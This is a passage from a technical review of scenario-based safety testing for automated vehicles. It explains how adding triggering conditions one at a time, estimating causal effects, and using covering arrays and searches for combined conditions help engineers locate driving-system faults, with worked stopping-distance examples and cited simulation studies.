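The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this kind of reasoning the method of difference in *A System of Logic* (1843). If something happens in one case but not in another, and the two cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. In driving tests it is usually only a part. In Conrad and Schildbach's radar example, the slower car was the circumstance that differed, but the late braking also required a curve and a radar with a narrow view.

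Suppose a tester adds snow, darkness, a cyclist, a pothole and a parked van all at once, and the robot crashes. Any one of the five conditions, or any combination of them, could be responsible, which makes 31 possible explanations that this one run can't distinguish. Six runs, one nominal and one for each condition, would show which of the five can cause the crash without the other four.

A pass with all five conditions is also hard to interpret, because one condition can offset another. A car that slows down for fog may avoid a cyclist it would have hit in clear weather.

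### From the trigger to the faulty part

Engineers cannot repair the snow. They have to find the functional insufficiency that the snow activated, and for this Expósito Jiménez and colleagues divide the robot's function into four parts:

| Part | What it does in the robot | Possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reads the lidars, merges their data and filters out the ground | Missing points or ghost points |
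| Perception algorithm | Builds the occupancy grid | A real object is missing from the grid |
| Decision | Finds the closest object and triggers the brake if it is too close | No brake signal for an object in the danger zone |
| Actuation | Applies the brake | The robot slows down less than expected |

This division also helps after a test, because engineers can compare each part's output in the two runs and look for the part whose output changed first. For example, ghost points in the lidar data will probably also change the grid, the decision and the braking.

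The order matters because an error often becomes visible far from its source. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) summarises the official investigation. The car detected her 5.2 seconds before the collision but classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object. When the classification changed, the software lost the record of her movement, so it predicted her path incorrectly. An engineer who looked only at the prediction would have found an error there, although it began in perception.

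The record of a single failed run rarely identifies the cause. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) explains that most modules run in every scenario, so a trace covers much of the code without locating the fault. Engineers can compare that trace with one from a second run in which the failure did not occur.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automated the comparison for simulated accidents. In one case, a car controlled by LAV, an open-source driving system, stopped unnecessarily in the middle of a roundabout. The researchers' program varied the surroundings until it found that one small change, removing a red truck, prevented the stop. The truck looked a little like a red traffic light and had raised the computed probability that braking was necessary from almost zero to about 0.2. LAV braked whenever this probability exceeded 0.1. Raising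 that threshold to 0.5 let the car drive through the roundabout even with the truck there, but raising the speed limit in the software made no difference.

The truck was the trigger, and the low threshold was a weakness that engineers could fix. But raising the threshold might make the car miss a real red light, and engineers could also blame the image-recognition model that responded to the truck. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to work out why a setting led to the accident.

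To narrow down the search, the program compares the messages that the modules send one another in the accident run and the accident-free run. It scores the difference between two messages from 0 (the same) to 1 (entirely different). The scores from the first few seconds, when the runs should be alike, measure the noise. The program then looks for sudden rises above that level, traces them back from the control commands and selects the module whose messages changed earliest.

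Feng and colleagues tried this on 144 accidents of 12 types and found a responsible setting for ten of the types. In the other two, the driving system lacked a feature, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side. In newer vehicles that use an end-to-end system, which has no separate modules to compare, the method can identify the trigger but not the faulty part.

Wan and colleagues apply the method of difference to the driving system's components. They keep the scenario the same and replace one component with an ideal substitute. For example, they replace the perception software's output with the true object positions stored in the simulator. If the collision then disappears, they attribute it to perception. Nobody has an ideal planner, so they test planning by replacing everything else, and if the car still crashes, the planner is at fault. The procedure identified the right component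 for all eight real bugs they tried. It assumes that only one component is faulty.

Even correctly locating a failure may not settle what to repair. For example, when Wan and colleagues replace the control component, the simulated car follows its planned path exactly. A skid on a wet road would therefore disappear, and the procedure would attribute the skid to control, even if the real mistake was planning for more grip than the road offered. Similarly, the lidar robot's deceleration is the first output to change in heavy rain, but the proposed remedy is for the decision part to start the emergency stop earlier.

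### One name, several changes

The argument from the snow test holds only if the two runs differ in one respect. But "heavy snow" in the tool-suite paper limits visibility, changes the light and reduces road friction. If the robot crashes only in the snow, the engineers know that the snow made the difference, but not which of its effects was responsible.

Testers can split the snow condition into three more tests, each changing only one of the three parameters. If the robot crashes with low friction alone and stops safely in the other two tests, they should look at braking and leave the lidar as it is. Such partial conditions can also occur on real roads. For example, a road can stay slippery under a clear sky for days after a snowfall. If the robot passes all three tests but still crashes in the complete snow scenario, the effects must be acting together.

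A name such as "heavy rain" also doesn't specify an amount. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* that Germany's weather service calls rain heavy when more than 10 mm falls in an hour, or more than 1.7 mm in ten minutes. Rain of 8 mm an hour is therefore heavy in the robot paper but not necessarily in a German forecast. Koopmann and colleagues warn that an extremely low threshold could make the effect vanish. The "heavy rain" runs would then include a lot of drizzle, which hardly affects the car.

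Adding a road user can change more than the tester intends. If a new cyclist forces the car in front to swerve and a crash follows, the tester can't tell whether the cyclist or the swerve caused it. Zhu's rule prevents this by requiring that existing road users be able to continue as before. The rule cannot apply to the ego vehicle, because the test measures its reaction. Any change caused by the ego vehicle's different reaction is part of the condition's effect.

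### Runs that differ by chance

Feng and colleagues observe that two runs with identical setups can differ. Suppose a robot crashes in one run out of ten whatever the weather. If a tester runs the nominal scenario once and the snow scenario once, there is a 9 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the robot crashes only in the snow run and the tester wrongly blames the snow. A tester who checked 50 harmless conditions this way would mistake four or five of them for triggers on average.

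Repeating both runs reduces the risk. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, ran every scenario 50 times because their simulated robot chooses its actions partly at random. In the lowest-scoring scenario they describe, the robot still completed its task in 28 of the 50 runs. A tester who ran it only once would more likely than not have seen the robot succeed.

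The nominal scenario needs as many repeats as the others, because even 50 safe runs do not rule out occasional failures. A robot that fails in 6 per cent of runs would still have a nearly 5 per cent chance of completing all 50 safely.

With repeats, the tester can estimate the size of the effect and a confidence interval around it. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) describes such a test for a change of vehicle. The researchers ran every driving scenario with both a BMW and a Lincoln and compared the number of infractions. They expected no difference and treated an interval that contained zero as consistent with that. This rule alone is too lenient for a safety test, because a handful of runs gives a wide interval, which may contain zero even if the condition is dangerous. The tester should also check how large an effect the interval includes.

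### The cyclist at the junction

Neurohr, of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), estimated the effects of three potential triggering conditions in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the scenario, a car with a front camera drives straight on at a three-armed junction in a town, and a cyclist turns left without giving way. Neurohr drew 900 random combinations of parameters, varying the car's target speed from 25 to 60 km/h, the cyclist's from 10 to 25 km/h, and the starting positions, parked cars and weather.

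The outcome measure was the required braking, which is how hard the car has to brake to avoid a collision. For each condition, Neurohr calculated the average causal effect, using the definition from Koopmann and colleagues:

ACE = E(φ | do(X = tc)) − E(φ | do(X = ¬tc))

Here φ is the outcome, E is its average, tc means the triggering condition is present, and ¬tc means it is absent. The do-operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, stands for an intervention that sets X to a value regardless of what would normally determine it and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Koopmann and colleagues also define a relative causal effect, which divides the first average by the second.

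| Comparison | Average effect on required braking | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|
| View blocked by a static object, against a clear view | 2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| Low light, against high light | 0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| High precipitation, against low precipitation | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

The difference and the ratio together imply that the required braking averaged about 2.5 m/s² with a clear view and 4.5 m/s² with a blocked one. For a car that can brake at 5 m/s², like the lidar robot, the blocked view would cut the average margin from about 2.5 m/s² to 0.5 m/s².

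The result for rain reflects a limitation of the simulator. Neurohr explains that CARLA did not implement the effect of precipitation, and concludes that "the simulation fails regarding precipitation". A tester who saw only the −0.03 might have removed rain from the list of conditions. To avoid this mistake, testers can check whether a condition changes what it should affect. If the camera images and the road's friction are the same in the rain run as in the dry run, the test doesn't show how the car copes with rain.

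A simulation can reveal some faults that would also occur on the road. For example, if the planning software calculates a wrong stopping distance from correct inputs, it will do the same in a real car. Neurohr lists a valid simulation among his requirements for using synthetic data, but he goes too far for such faults when he adds that "real knowledge can not be gained from a simulation". His warning is justified for the effects of weather on sensors and tyres, because the result can be no better than the models of rain, lenses and rubber.

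### When nobody can set the condition

Koopmann and colleagues compare such tests with randomised controlled trials in medicine, in which one group gets a treatment and another a placebo. They doubt that trials on public roads are feasible, because other people could be hurt. Nobody may create black ice on a street to see what an automated car does. Engineers therefore also want to learn from ordinary drives, where they don't control the weather and a direct comparison can mislead them.

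Suppose a fleet operates in two cities, a rainy one with slow streets and a dry one with fast roads. The cars need the following braking on average, in m/s²:

| | Slow streets | Fast roads |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 | 4 |
| Rain | 3 | 5 |

Rain adds 1 m/s² on both slow streets and fast roads. But if 80 per cent of the rainy drives take place on slow streets and 80 per cent of the dry drives on fast roads, the overall averages are 3.4 m/s² for rain and 3.6 m/s² for dry weather, so rain appears to make driving slightly safer. Engineers can correct this by giving both kinds of weather the same mix of roads. If the drives in each kind of weather are split equally between slow streets and fast roads, the averages become 4 m/s² for rain and 3 m/s² for dry weather, which gives the true difference of 1 m/s².

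Pearl's theory has a general formula for this correction:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) × P(S = s)

In the example, Y is the required braking, X is the weather and S is the type of road. S has to account for whatever influences both the condition and the outcome, but must not include consequences of the condition. If a car drives more slowly because it is raining, the lower speed is part of the rain's effect, and correcting for it would remove that part.

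In a single-condition test on one road, the tester controls the rain and keeps the road the same, so a difference between roads can't be mistaken for an effect of the rain. Neurohr's occlusion result is less direct. His parameters include the parked cars, but whether those cars hide the cyclist also depends on the positions of the cyclist and the ego vehicle, which can themselves affect the required braking. He therefore had to correct for such influences using a graph of assumed causal links, and his estimate of 2.01 m/s² is reliable only if that graph is correct.

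### What many baselines add

Comparing two runs shows the effect of a condition in only one nominal scenario. In Zhu's invented example, a roadworks beacon caused trouble when the car turned right but not when it followed another vehicle. Averaging over many baselines shows how much a condition matters across a class of situations and lets engineers rank conditions. At Neurohr's junction, a blocked view had more than twice the effect of low light, which is a reason to work on blocked views first.

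The average still applies only to certain scenarios. Koopmann and colleagues give every causal claim a context, a list of statements about what the scenarios contain. Neurohr's context includes the junction and the cyclist and excludes roadworks, so his figures don't apply to a motorway.

Within the context, the average depends on the mix of scenarios. Neurohr drew his parameters evenly from their ranges for simplicity, but real traffic is not evenly distributed. Koopmann and colleagues consider staying within the context more important than matching the real frequencies exactly. That is reasonable when a condition has about the same effect everywhere. But if a blocked view matters a lot at 60 km/h and hardly at all at 25 km/h, a sample with more slow drives will give a smaller average.

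Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. According to *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a condition has a causal effect if and only if the average outcome with it differs from the average without it. For example, fog might make a car slow down early in half of the baselines, reducing the required braking by 1 m/s², but hide an obstacle in the other half, increasing it by 1 m/s². The average effect would be zero, so fog would have no causal effect by this criterion, even though it made half of the baselines more dangerous.

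Testers with enough resources should therefore run each baseline both with and without the condition and record the difference for each one. For 900 baselines, this takes 1,800 runs, not counting repeats. The testers can then calculate the average difference and find the baselines in which the condition did the most harm.

### Starting from a failure

Other methods search for entire scenarios in which the system fails, without starting from a nominal scenario. Hodge and colleagues do this with language models. Their simulated robot has to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model writes the layouts and another criticises them. After each simulation, the program prompts for similar layouts if the robot did badly and for something new if it did well.

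Hodge and colleagues count an entire scenario as a triggering condition if the robot violates a safety requirement at any time during it. Their search found more failing scenarios than two random generators did, but a complete layout of obstacles and tiles does not show engineers what to repair. The researchers therefore look for themes in the descriptions of the failing scenarios, such as a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point.

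A theme of this kind is a good candidate for the cause, but the search does not separate it from other features of the layout. The language model mostly chose the maximum of ten obstacles and twenty tiles, so layouts with a dense cluster tended to be crowded and long as well. When the model revised a layout to thin out the obstacles near the start, collisions over 50 runs fell from 144 to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs instead of 2. If the cluster had been the only problem, both figures should have fallen. The revision may have changed other things too, so this comparison does not isolate the cluster's effect either.

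Engineers can also isolate the cause by removing elements from a failing scenario. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) does this in the CARLA simulator with PlanT 2.0, a neural network that plans a car's path. The paper removes one object at a time, leaves the rest of the scene unchanged and measures how the driving changes. The logic is the same as when adding one condition, except that the failing run comes first.

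Removing one object at a time can take many runs. A scene with 30 objects and 50 repeats of each version needs 1,550 runs, including those of the original scene. If a single object is responsible, removing half of the candidates at a time is quicker and finds the object in about five rounds. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes another way to save runs, in which a program first identifies the elements that have to change for the failure to disappear, then varies only these to find a version that passes. The researchers tested it with budgets of 100 to 400 simulation runs.

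Adding one condition at a time can reveal causes that removing one at a time would miss. If two parked vans each hide the same pedestrian, the car still fails after the tester removes just one van, so neither van appears to be a cause. Adding each van separately to an empty street would reveal both causes. Removal works better when a failure needs several conditions together, because a test with one added condition would never produce it.

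Once engineers know the cause, they can also write better tests for the repaired software. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) take a failure found by automated search, extract a pattern that represents its cause and have a language model propose variations. A variation might change the weather or move a vehicle but keep the conflict between two road users' routes that led to the collision. If the repaired software passes the original scenario but fails the variations, the engineers may have fixed only that case, not the underlying weakness. The approach depends on a correct diagnosis, and Cao and colleagues attribute some of the method's remaining failures to incomplete or conflicting evidence about the cause.

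All these comparisons need a scenario that engineers can run again, but after an incident on the road they may have only a recording. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) presents a method for heavy vehicles that ranks possible causes from the recording alone. If the engineers later reconstruct the incident in a simulator, they can test the highest-ranked condition by removing it and running the scenario again.

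## What do single-condition tests miss, and how are combinations added?

A test with one added condition can isolate a cause, but it cannot produce a failure that needs two conditions at once. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues restrict only their first round of tests to single conditions. They do not describe how to combine conditions afterwards, though their lidar robot example shows why testers need to do so.

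### Two passes and a collision

Suppose the robot drives at a constant 50 km/h and starts its emergency stop when the object is 40.1 m away. In fog, its software waits for more lidar scans before confirming an object, so the response takes 1.3 seconds instead of 1.0. On a wet road, the robot brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5. Both changes are assumed, and the results are calculated from the robot's published values rather than measured.

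| Run | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 33.2 m | Stops 7.0 m before the object |
| Slower response | 37.3 m | Stops 2.8 m before the object |
| Weaker braking | 38.0 m | Stops 2.1 m before the object |
| Both | 42.2 m | Hits the object at about 4 m/s |

A tester who adds the fog and the wet road in separate tests records two passes and misses the collision that occurs when they are combined. Neither change is extreme. Vassilev and colleagues cite average response times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles in California, with a standard deviation of 0.54 seconds.

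Two conditions interact when their joint effect differs from what their separate effects predict, and whether they do depends on what is measured. The slower response adds 4.2 m to the stopping distance and the weaker braking adds 4.8 m. Together they add 9.0 m, which is the sum, so they do not interact in stopping distance. They do interact in the test results, because the vehicle passes with either condition alone but crashes with both. A tester could have predicted the crash from the distances recorded in the separate tests, but not from the pass results alone.

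Other interactions do appear in the distances. If the robot speeds up at 2 m/s² during a one-second response, it needs 7.0 m more than in the nominal run. If its braking is also weaker, it needs 13.3 m more, which is 1.5 m more than the sum of the two separate effects. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so weak brakes add more distance at a higher speed.

### Failures in combination

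Stopping distance can be calculated with a formula, but nobody has a formula for what a neural network recognises in bad weather. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured it in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*. They added fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground to 7,481 street photographs from KITTI, a public collection recorded from a car. Each condition had nine strengths, from none to full. They then tested how well three image-recognition models detected the vehicles. A model met the requirement if its F1 score, which falls with every missed vehicle and every false detection, was at least 0.65 out of 1.

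| Conditions varied together | Cases (a model with a set of conditions) | Cases with at least one failing setting |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15 | 5 |
| Two | 27 | 19 |
| Three | 21 | 19 |

A pair also counts as failing if one of its conditions fails alone, so the jump from 5 single failures to 19 failing pairs does not by itself prove an interaction. But the single failures can account for at most 18 of those pairs, so at least one model failed under two conditions together although it passed each one separately at every strength.

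The mixtures that cause a failure depend on the model. In medium fog and the lowest light, YOLO11s scored 0.643 and failed, while the other two models passed with 0.663 and 0.667, although YOLO11s had been the best of the three on the unedited photographs. The experiment used edited images and scored only detection, so it does not show how often a car would crash.

Planning software can fail under combinations of conditions too. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes simulated tests of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Failures rarely came from a single extreme factor, such as a short time to collision, so testing only extreme values of one factor would miss most of them. In one scenario, failures occurred even when the time to collision was above 30 seconds. Oscillations in the car's driving could grow until it left its lane and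 hit a wall or a pole.

### Interactions with the baseline

A condition can also interact with the nominal scenario, as Zhu's roadworks beacon did with the right turn. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) looked for such interactions in Alpamayo R1, a neural network that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation. They added random noise to images from recorded drives at levels of 10, 30, 50 and 70, and noted the highest level at which the average error of the planned path stayed within 15 per cent of its normal value.

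| Driving task | Recorded clips | Highest tolerable noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nudging to the right | 7 | 30 |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 |
| Passing | 177 | 70 |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 |
| Stop signals | 302 | 70 |
| Intersections | 344 | 70 |

The limit for all clips combined was 50. A team that used only intersections as its baseline would have set it at 70, which is too high for lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights and crossing cars stand out even in a noisy image, whereas a car nudging past an obstacle has to locate the edge of its lane to the centimetre.

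The most harmful condition also varied with the task. Fog had the worst effect at stop signals and during passing, and heavy noise had the worst effect when the car nudged to the right. Failures could still be severe in tasks with a high tolerance. When a disturbance changed the model's written explanation, the path deviation fell into the two most severe groups in 11.8 per cent of cases at stop signals, compared with 2.9 per cent in lane keeping.

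The limits are uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for lane keeping runs from 10 to 70, the nudging result is based on seven clips, and the study covers one model. The evidence is strongest for right turns, which reached 70 in 97.5 per cent of the statistical resamples. These results are a good reason not to use one baseline to represent a whole domain, but they do not justify any particular limit.

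### When one condition hides another

Combined tests can also miss faults, because one condition can mask another. Suppose heavy rain alone makes the robot hit the object. If the tester adds fog and the robot brakes for the droplets long before reaching the object, the run contains two faults but no collision, and a tester who counts only collisions records a pass.

Dense traffic can also hide a hazard. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that denser traffic does not necessarily produce more violations, because it may slow vehicles and reduce the risk. A car that cannot stop on ice at 50 km/h may look safe in a queue at 15 km/h.

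Masking is therefore a reason to keep the single-condition tests after adding combinations. It also means that a passed combination test is evidence only if the tester has checked that every condition in it could take effect.

### Why not test every combination?

The obvious cure for missed interactions is to test all combinations, but their number grows far too fast. For 40 conditions in one nominal scenario, the counts are:

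| Conditions per test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| One | 40 |
| Two | 780 |
| Three | 9,880 |
| Any number | About 1.1 trillion |

If each condition has a light, a medium and a heavy form, there are 7,020 possible pairs and 266,760 possible triples. Each additional nominal scenario adds the same number of combinations again.

In *A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis*, Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez (2021) did the same calculation for a table of 12 driving factors, such as climate, road shape and lighting, in the preliminary version of ISO 21448. Each factor has between 4 and 16 values, which gives 169,554,739,200 combinations, not counting different speeds or distances.

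### Covering arrays

A tester can save runs by testing several pairs at once. For example, a run with fog, darkness and a jaywalker contains three pairs. In t-way combinatorial testing, the tester chooses a number t and requires every combination of values of any t factors to appear in at least one run. A list of runs that meets this requirement is called a covering array. The example below has t = 2 and four conditions, each either present or absent.

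| Run | Fog | Wet road | Darkness | Jaywalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

Any two columns include all four possibilities: neither condition, only the first, only the second, and both. Testing every combination would take 16 runs. A nominal run plus four single-condition runs would also take five runs, but would never test two conditions together.

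The table can also show which pair of conditions causes a failure. Each pair occurs in exactly two runs, and no other pair occurs in the same two. If runs 2 and 5 fail and the rest pass, the wet road and the darkness together caused the failures. This works only if a single combination is at fault, it causes a failure every time, and no other condition masks it.

For 40 conditions, the same construction needs only nine runs. Run 1 is the nominal scenario, and each condition appears in a different selection of five of the other eight runs. There are 56 such selections, enough for all 40 conditions, and any two selections overlap, so every pair of conditions occurs together in at least one run. But each of the eight runs then contains 25 conditions on average. Many of these would be incompatible, and they would mask one another. Testers would also learn very little about the cause of a failure.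 If the tester allows at most four conditions per run, each run covers at most six pairs, so covering all 780 pairs takes at least 130 runs.

Factors with more than two values need more runs, but still far fewer than testing every combination would. For the 12 factors in the ISO table, Madala and colleagues generated 266 combinations that cover all pairs, 4,032 that cover all triples and 55,075 that cover all groups of four.

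### Do failures involve only a few factors?

Covering arrays are attractive because most failures in ordinary software depend on only a few factors. According to figures cited by Madala and colleagues, testing all pairs of factors exposes about 62 to 97 per cent of faults, all triples 87 to 99 per cent, and all groups of four 96 to 100 per cent. They add that nobody has yet verified this for automated vehicles.

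There is reason to doubt that it carries over to learned perception, because a conventional program often branches on two or three variables at a time, whereas a neural network responds to the entire image. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) gives a simulator example involving trouser colour, which is unlikely to be on a list of triggering conditions. A network detected both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and trousers were both changed to white, it missed the car. With a different model of white car, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian.

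Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) name two further differences in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. A fault in a learned function may not recur every time a combination occurs, so testing the combination once may not be enough. Conditions on the road may also differ from those in the training data and the tests.

Cody and colleagues ran an experiment on handwritten digits in response to critics who argued that coverage has no correlation with a neural network's errors. They trained a network on upright digits, tested it on rotated ones, and sorted the rotated digits by whether all their pairs of features had occurred in the training data. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network recognised 49 per cent of the digits whose pairs had all occurred and 18 per cent of the others.

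This rebuts the general claim but leaves the question open for driving. In early trials, the correlation disappeared when the researchers left out the one feature that depended on rotation. Pair coverage is informative only if the list of factors includes the ones the network responds to, and nobody has a complete list for a network that interprets street scenes.

### Leaving out impossible and independent combinations

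*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that covers all pairs of values except those the tester has declared impossible. Its small example has three kinds of weather, two road shapes and three manoeuvres. These give 21 pairs, but a car cannot turn left on a straight road without a junction, so 20 remain. At each step, the tool chooses the scenario that covers the most new pairs. After a first scenario with sun, a straight road and driving straight on, it chooses rain, a T-junction and a U-turn, which covers three more pairs.

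The tool then places each scenario on a map and runs it. If nothing goes wrong, it adds another vehicle timed to reach the same point as the ego vehicle, and adjusts the added vehicle's starting position to provoke a collision. In tests of Apollo's planning and control, 5 of the 45 original scenarios led to a collision or a near miss, compared with 130 of the 273 altered ones. Pair coverage provided varied baselines, but most of the dangerous cases appeared only after the tool added the extra vehicle. Some of those cases may have been hard for any driver to avoid.

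Madala and colleagues reduce the number of combinations by identifying which factors depend on one another. In their example, rain can put puddles on a road, but neither affects the time of day. The largest group of mutually dependent factors has two members, so they set t to 2, which reduces the 36 combinations of weather, road condition and time of day to 12. These 12 still cover every pair of values, including pairs with the time of day, but omit most triples. Rain on a road with puddles, for instance, appears only at night, so the tests would miss a fault that occurs only when those two conditions coincide with daylight.

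One experiment compared pairwise selection with testing all combinations of five parameters in a simulated motorway scenario where another car cuts in. Testing all combinations took 640 tests and 225 minutes, while pairwise selection took 80 tests and 104 minutes. Both revealed the same two causes of collisions, but each cause was a single factor, a starting position that left too little room between the cars. Tests of one factor at a time could have found them too, so the experiment shows that pairwise selection saves time but not that it finds interactions between factors.

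The rule for choosing t also has a gap, because factors that are independent in the world can still interact in their effects on the vehicle. For example, darkness does not make a road wet, but it can delay detection while a wet road lengthens the braking distance, as in the robot's collision.

### Proposals from 2026

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine a relevance filter with a covering array. Their filter is a function that returns 1 if a scenario matters for the vehicle function under test and 0 if it does not. From the scenarios that remain, they want the smallest set that meets four requirements:

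- It tests every class of scenario that the engineers track often enough.
- It includes the edges of each parameter's range.
- It covers every possible combination of two or three influential factors.
- It tests every way in which the function can go wrong, according to the hazard analysis.

The first requirement can be expensive. To estimate the success rate in one class to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, their formula requires

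n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent tests. For a margin of 10 percentage points and an error probability of 5 per cent, that makes 185 tests per class.

Arab and colleagues propose this set in April 2026 but do not build it. Their case study, in which a car must avoid a lorry blocking a T-junction, instead uses 1,880 simulations on dense grids. The grids still show an interaction. Braking alone avoids the lorry only if the time to collision is at least v/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h this is 0.7 seconds on a road with a coefficient of 1.0 and 1.4 seconds at 0.5, so no single limit on time or on friction could describe where the car is safe.

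Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, address how to tell when a test campaign has covered enough. Their measure, published in August, counts pairs because they expect failures to arise from the context and the behaviour together. It has the form

Cov = α × (coverage of single features) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. The pairs link features such as the type of encounter and its level of risk, so they are not necessarily two triggering conditions.

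A combined score can also hide the untested combinations it is meant to reveal. For the four conditions in the covering array above, a nominal run and four single-condition runs would cover each individual value and 18 of the 24 pairs of values. With α at 0.5, the score would be 0.875, even though no run contained two conditions. Testers should therefore report pair coverage separately.

Cui and colleagues also distinguish the conditions a tester requested from those that occurred. They use simulators in which a neural network generates the scene, and a request for a pedestrian on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. In their main experiment, 304 of 360 requests became complete test runs and 56 became only partial ones. Even a complete run counts only if it is plausible and does not repeat an earlier one. Checking which conditions occurred would also help with masking,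 since a pair that never took effect would not count as covered.

### Singles, then chosen pairs, then search

Defenders of single-condition tests can accept all of this and still start with single conditions, then add the pairs most likely to matter and use random or search-based tests for the rest. None of these studies evaluates the whole sequence, but there is evidence for parts of it.

The tester can use the single tests to help choose pairs by recording how much of the safety margin each condition uses up. In the nominal run, the robot stops with 7.0 m to spare.

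| Condition alone | Margin used | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| Response time of 1.3 s | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 4.8 m | 2.1 m |
| Braking at 4.5 m/s² | 2.1 m | 4.8 m |
| Sensing range of 35 m | 5.1 m | 1.8 m |

The slower response and the shorter range together would use 9.3 m, so that pair should be among the first tested. The slower response and braking at 4.5 m/s² would use 6.3 m, leaving only 0.6 m, so that pair should be tested too. Pairs that leave several metres can be tested later. The sums are only a guide, because the combined effect of some conditions, such as speed and weak brakes, is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

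Two conditions that affect the same vehicle function are candidates for a combined test even when no margins are available to add up. The results of Li and colleagues support this for perception, where fog and low light both degrade the same image. Zhu's catalogue already records the function that each condition affects, so a team could sort its pairs with little extra work. But this may only modestly reduce the number of pairs to test. If 25 of 40 conditions affect sensing, 10 affect planning and 5 affect braking, 355 of the 780 possible pairs still share a function.

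A test of combined conditions cannot reveal an interaction between them if the simulator applies only the stricter of their two limits, as the tool-suite paper's rule does for visibility. The tester has to model how the effects combine.

How often two conditions occur together also matters. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models vehicles whose perception and driving decisions can both fail, and finds simultaneous failures unlikely for the rates it assumes. This is a reason to limit testing of rare pairs, but a weaker one when the conditions share a cause. If 2 per cent of drives are foggy and 10 per cent are on wet roads, both conditions would occur in 0.2 per cent of drives if they were independent. If half of all foggy drives are on wet roads, both occur in 1 per cent of drives, five times as often.

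Testing conditions in pairs cannot reveal failures that need three or more conditions. Random tests can, but a small number of runs is likely to include a given triple only if each run contains many conditions. Suppose there are 40 possible conditions, each present in a run with a probability of one half, so a run contains 20 on average. After 50 runs, the chance that a given triple has never occurred is only about 1 in 800. If runs contain four conditions on average, the chance that the triple occurs at least once in 50 runs is only about 5 per cent.

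A search uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Tuncali and colleagues ran 195 tests from a covering array on a scene with a jaywalker, and 67 ended in a collision. They then varied seven of the runs that had passed most narrowly and found five more collisions. Li and colleagues used a search to map where each image-recognition model fails under three conditions, and needed about 69 of the 729 possible settings on average. Search therefore has the best experimental support of the methods for adding combinations, though only in simulators and on edited images. Choosing pairs by shared part or shared margin is still a proposal, and nobody has compared it with a covering array of the same size.

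## What have tests organised by triggering condition found?

The most recent results come from tests with the overtaking car for which Zhu worked out ranges of position and speed. *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles* (Zhu, Philipp and Howar, 2025) reports these tests of a simulated driving system, and Zhu's dissertation describes the runs in detail.

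### One overtaking car, three results

The driving system was Baidu's Apollo, run in the CARLA simulator. Apollo received perfect information about its surroundings, so the runs tested only how it predicted other vehicles' movements and planned its own. The ego vehicle passed a run if it hit nothing. It passed the nominal scenario, in which it followed another car. Zhu then added the overtaking car and the halted vehicle.

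| Run | Overtaking car's start | Its speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No such car | – | Passed |
| A | 190 m mark | 9 m/s | Stopped 16.3 m from the car |
| B | 190 m mark | 11.11 m/s | Stopped 5.6 m from the car |
| C | 210 m mark | 11.11 m/s | Collision |

The oncoming car that started further away caused the collision. It took longer to reach the halted vehicle, and the ego vehicle kept approaching in the meantime. If the ego vehicle kept its starting speed of 20 km/h, the oncoming car would pull out 75 m ahead of it in run A, 80 m in B and 70 m in C. Without braking, the two would meet 5.2, 4.8 and 4.2 seconds after it pulled out, which matches the order of the results.

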